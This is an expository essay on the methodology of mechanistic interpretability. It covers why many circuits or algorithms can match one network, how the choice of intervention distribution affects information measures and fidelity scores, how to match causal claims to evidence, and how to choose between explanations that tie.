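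Two of the formulas that matched this network, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent. They match the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The matches differ more substantially in location, since either of two neurons can stand for the step "at least one". Both neurons pass the interchange test, so changing either one changes the output as the formula predicts. It would be a mistake to call either neuron the only place where the network computes this step.

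The circuit search also uses a weak test, faithfulness, which requires only that a circuit work by itself. Requiring completeness and minimality too would probably exclude many of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which researchers must justify leaving a component out. They doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit would be enough, because rejecting a quite different explanation just because it has one extra node seems arbitrary.

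Richer training only partly reduced the problem. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised total readings from 107,000 to 285,000. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

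### When the map can be anything

In algorithm-first searches, researchers often recode the network's activity before looking for a match. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when the recoding may be arbitrarily complex. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, given four further assumptions:

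1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activity produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the second assumption means the recoding can identify the input, and the third means it can map that input to an activity that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The recoding can then act as a giant lookup table, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

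They also trained three kinds of recoding. The simplest left single neurons as they were, the second allowed linear maps such as rotations, and the third allowed non-linear maps, using a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs, the match with the algorithm under linear maps was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest where the network does the comparison. Under non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of where the comparison happens.

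The language model experiments tested the Pythia models, a family with published snapshots from throughout training, on the indirect object task. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names.

| Pythia model with 410 million parameters | Can it do the task? | Match with a linear map | Match with the most complex map |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | no | poor | nearly perfect |
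| fully trained | yes | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |

The proof assumes that the network already performs the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained model, where the recoding must have supplied the solution. The linear map followed the model's progress more closely, but it too sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so it may also have learned part of the solution.

Sutter and colleagues measured these matches on sentences kept out of the recoding's training, but this ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. The match was poor on a harder test, in which the sentences used only names absent from training. This failure of stability suggests that researchers should test a match on inputs that differ systematically from those used to find it.

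One algorithm for the pairs task stores a copy of the first object. Even with the complex map, the match with this algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small to find the match. The proof guarantees only that a recoding exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the proof with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost any physical system runs almost any program if "running a program" is defined loosely enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept such matches for controlling one precisely defined behaviour, but not for predicting what a system will do with new inputs. Prediction requires the network itself to sort new inputs into the algorithm's categories, and a recoding unrelated to how the network works gives no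 reason to expect that it will.

This seems the right way to divide the cases, but it leaves open which recodings are native to a network. Linear maps are a plausible choice, and they tracked training better here, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this into a formal argument for linearity. If some information is non-linear, a linear map will miss it, and a more flexible map may produce a spurious match.

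### Which interventions, and how often

Information measures also depend on which distribution over interventions is chosen. They need a probability for each setting of the cause, and nothing in the network determines how often an experimenter should use each setting.

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, were early to apply such a measure to network layers. They set each unit in a layer independently to a random value, with all values equally likely. The effective information (EI) is the mutual information between those settings and the next layer's activity. They don't mention specificity, but EI is the undivided information that philosophers use to measure fine control.

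They split EI into two parts. Sensitivity adds up what each connection would transmit if it were the only one, and degeneracy is what is lost because connections overlap:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy.

Suppose one unit adds up two others, each of which is 0 or 1. Either connection alone would transmit 1 bit, so sensitivity is 2 bits. With both connected, the sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an EI of 1.5 bits. The remaining 0.5 bits is degeneracy, which arises because a sum of 1 doesn't show which unit was on.

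Marrow and colleagues tracked EI while training small networks to classify irises and handwritten digits. EI changed most when errors were falling fastest, and was generally flat once the networks began to overfit. Layers that the task didn't need changed little in sensitivity or degeneracy. The study used only three runs per task and layers of a few units, so it illustrates the measure more than it provides evidence about large models.

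They chose equal probabilities partly because randomisation rules out mere correlation, and partly because they wanted a measure that does not depend on any one dataset. But this measure gives full weight to settings that may never occur. In an invented example, a component has four levels of activity, and ordinary text puts it at level 0 for 99 per cent of tokens and at level 1 for the rest.

| What the component does | Information with equal settings | Information with ordinary settings |
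|---|---|---|
| every level has a different effect | 2 bits | 0.08 bits |
| level 0 differs from all the others | 0.81 bits | 0.08 bits |
| level 3 differs from all the others | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

The last two components get the same verdict under equal settings, although the third never has an effect in practice, and the first two get the same verdict under ordinary settings. Setting units independently also produces combinations that no input produces, such as the one that made the description of the network for comparing pairs fail.

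Testing with equal settings therefore measures what a component could do, rather than what it does under ordinary settings. Marrow and colleagues think random settings indicate how a network handles unfamiliar data. That seems doubtful for hidden layers, because even unfamiliar data reaches them only through earlier layers.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the same dependence explicit for accuracy scores. Every such score is an average over some distribution of inputs and some distribution of interventions, and Asiaee asks researchers to declare both. The method then puts an interval around the score that, unlike an ordinary one, stays valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. With 5,000 trials and 95 per cent confidence, the simplest interval extends 0.019 either side of the estimate if the researcher fixes the number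 of trials in advance, and 0.046 if it has to allow for constant checking. A version that takes advantage of scores that vary little needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments.

One experiment compared a network that reads handwritten digits with simpler versions that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial replaced some of the kept units' values in both networks with those from another image, then checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

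| How the simpler network was made | Agreement, 10% chance of swapping each unit | Agreement, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| keep the units whose activity varies most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| merge units using learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| keep units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

The method could certify that all three agree with the original at least 90 per cent of the time when there were few swaps, but it could certify none of them when there were many. A claim that a simple model is faithful is therefore incomplete unless the researcher states how severe the interventions were. Passing the test with few swaps is also little evidence of which units matter, since a random half of them passed.

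Asiaee also tested circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. The test runs the model on an altered prompt, restores some attention heads to their values on the original prompt, and measures how much of the original preference for the right name returns. Circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all recovered between 96 and 97 per cent on average, and the method certified each at 90 per cent after about 100 trials. More trials would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't show which circuit is the right size. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a score but doesn't establish whether the score identifies the right causal structure.

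### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues address this second problem by sorting claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest covers correlations, the next covers the average effects of interventions, and the highest covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

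They add that evidence usually narrows the possibilities to a group of explanations rather than a single one. A magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, and only a magnet shows the difference. The 85 XOR circuits are similarly indistinguishable until someone finds a test that separates them. How far to narrow the group depends on the purpose. Steering a model may require finding only the right group of directions, whereas editing one piece of its knowledge requires finding the individual element.

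In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In typical cases, researchers had patched a component and then wrote that it "encodes" something, or that they had found "the" circuit. The estimate depends heavily on how one reads verbs like "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues treat as potentially a claim at the highest level. Many researchers may mean only that the information is there, and Joshi and colleagues counted possible readings rather than what the researchers intended.

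The top level is also easier to reach in a neural network than in most sciences, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one component removed and see what would have happened. It is harder to decide what else to hold fixed. If backup heads take over when the name movers are missing, the result depends on whether the researcher holds the backups fixed too.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state the assumptions that connect a test result to a causal conclusion, as economists routinely do.

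| Method | What researchers report | What the causal claim also assumes |
|---|---|---|
| activation patching | the output changes | the patch doesn't open a route the model normally leaves unused |
| steering with an SAE feature | behaviour changes | the feature is one of the model's own units, and not an arbitrary mixture |
| causal abstraction | high interchange accuracy | the search found a match and didn't create it |

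Under one proposal, a paper that makes a causal claim should say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. It should then number its assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as causal support, and three did so in part. The only two that clearly separated the score from causal support were critiques of existing methods.

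A larger audit of 30 papers again found none with a section on assumptions, and counted between 19 and 26 that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled. The audit adds less evidence than it seems to, because the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The two coders also agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

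Some verdicts in the smaller audit look harsh. For example, Lin and Liu record no test of assumptions in the indirect object paper, although Wang and colleagues searched there for sets of heads whose removal would show that their circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Makelov and colleagues' dormant route shows how a patch can have the expected effect for the wrong reason, and readers can judge that risk better if the paper names it.

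### Choosing between explanations that tie

Disclosure helps readers judge an explanation, but two explanations may rest on the same assumptions and pass the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with a case in which two teams gave inconsistent but seemingly valid explanations of how one model performs an algorithmic task. They propose comparing explanations by their virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Their list draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science and includes accuracy, simplicity, unification and fruitfulness, which is success with data that wasn't available when the explanation was devised.

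Simplicity settles some ties easily. Under Woodward's (P\*), "red" and a complete list of shades with the right rule explain Sophie's pecking equally well, but "red" is obviously simpler. In harder cases, the result depends on how simplicity is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and they warn that these measures may rank explanations differently.

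The two equivalent XOR formulas are a small example. Written with "and", "or" and "not", the first has four operations and the second has five:

- not (A and B), and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

If "not both" and "neither" count as single operations, each formula has three operations. Whether the first formula is simpler than the second or just as simple therefore depends on the vocabulary, even though both describe the same neurons doing the same thing. Feature labels have the same problem, since "red" is short only because English has a word for it.

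It is also unclear whether the simpler explanation of a network is more likely to be true. Geiger, Harding and Icard give one reason to expect this: people and neural networks both seem to learn by finding compact solutions. But a trained network can contain spare copies and backups, which the simplest explanation will tend to leave out.

A related virtue is being hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small change improves the score. When two explanations fit the data equally well, the simpler one scores higher. Both may still be hard to vary, since the test compares each explanation only with slightly changed versions of itself.

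Unification looks more promising, but their formula for it doesn't help with exact ties. It compares the probability that an explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

log [P(all the data) / (P(first observation) × P(second observation) × …)].

They call this co-explanation, and unification is its average over the data expected under the explanation. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times. Under the explanation "it has two heads or two tails, with equal probability", each toss has a probability of 1/2 and so does the whole series, so the explanation scores 9 bits. Under "it has two heads", each toss and the whole series have a probability of 1, so that explanation scores 0, though it fits the data better. Rival algorithms that each predict every output of a network with certainty also all score 0.

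The informal idea of unification can still help us choose between two circuits that explain a behaviour equally well. If one of them uses attention heads that do a similar job in other tasks, that is a reason to prefer it. This depends on evidence about the other tasks, which the original test didn't include. We need to check that the heads are selective, because a component that every task depends on would also seem to unify them.

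Fruitfulness, the virtue closest to stability, also depends on new evidence. The recodings that matched an untrained language model did well on familiar names and badly on new ones, so they were accurate but not fruitful. New evidence will not break some ties between explanations. The two XOR formulas, for example, agree on every possible input and every corresponding intervention because they are the same explanation written in two ways.
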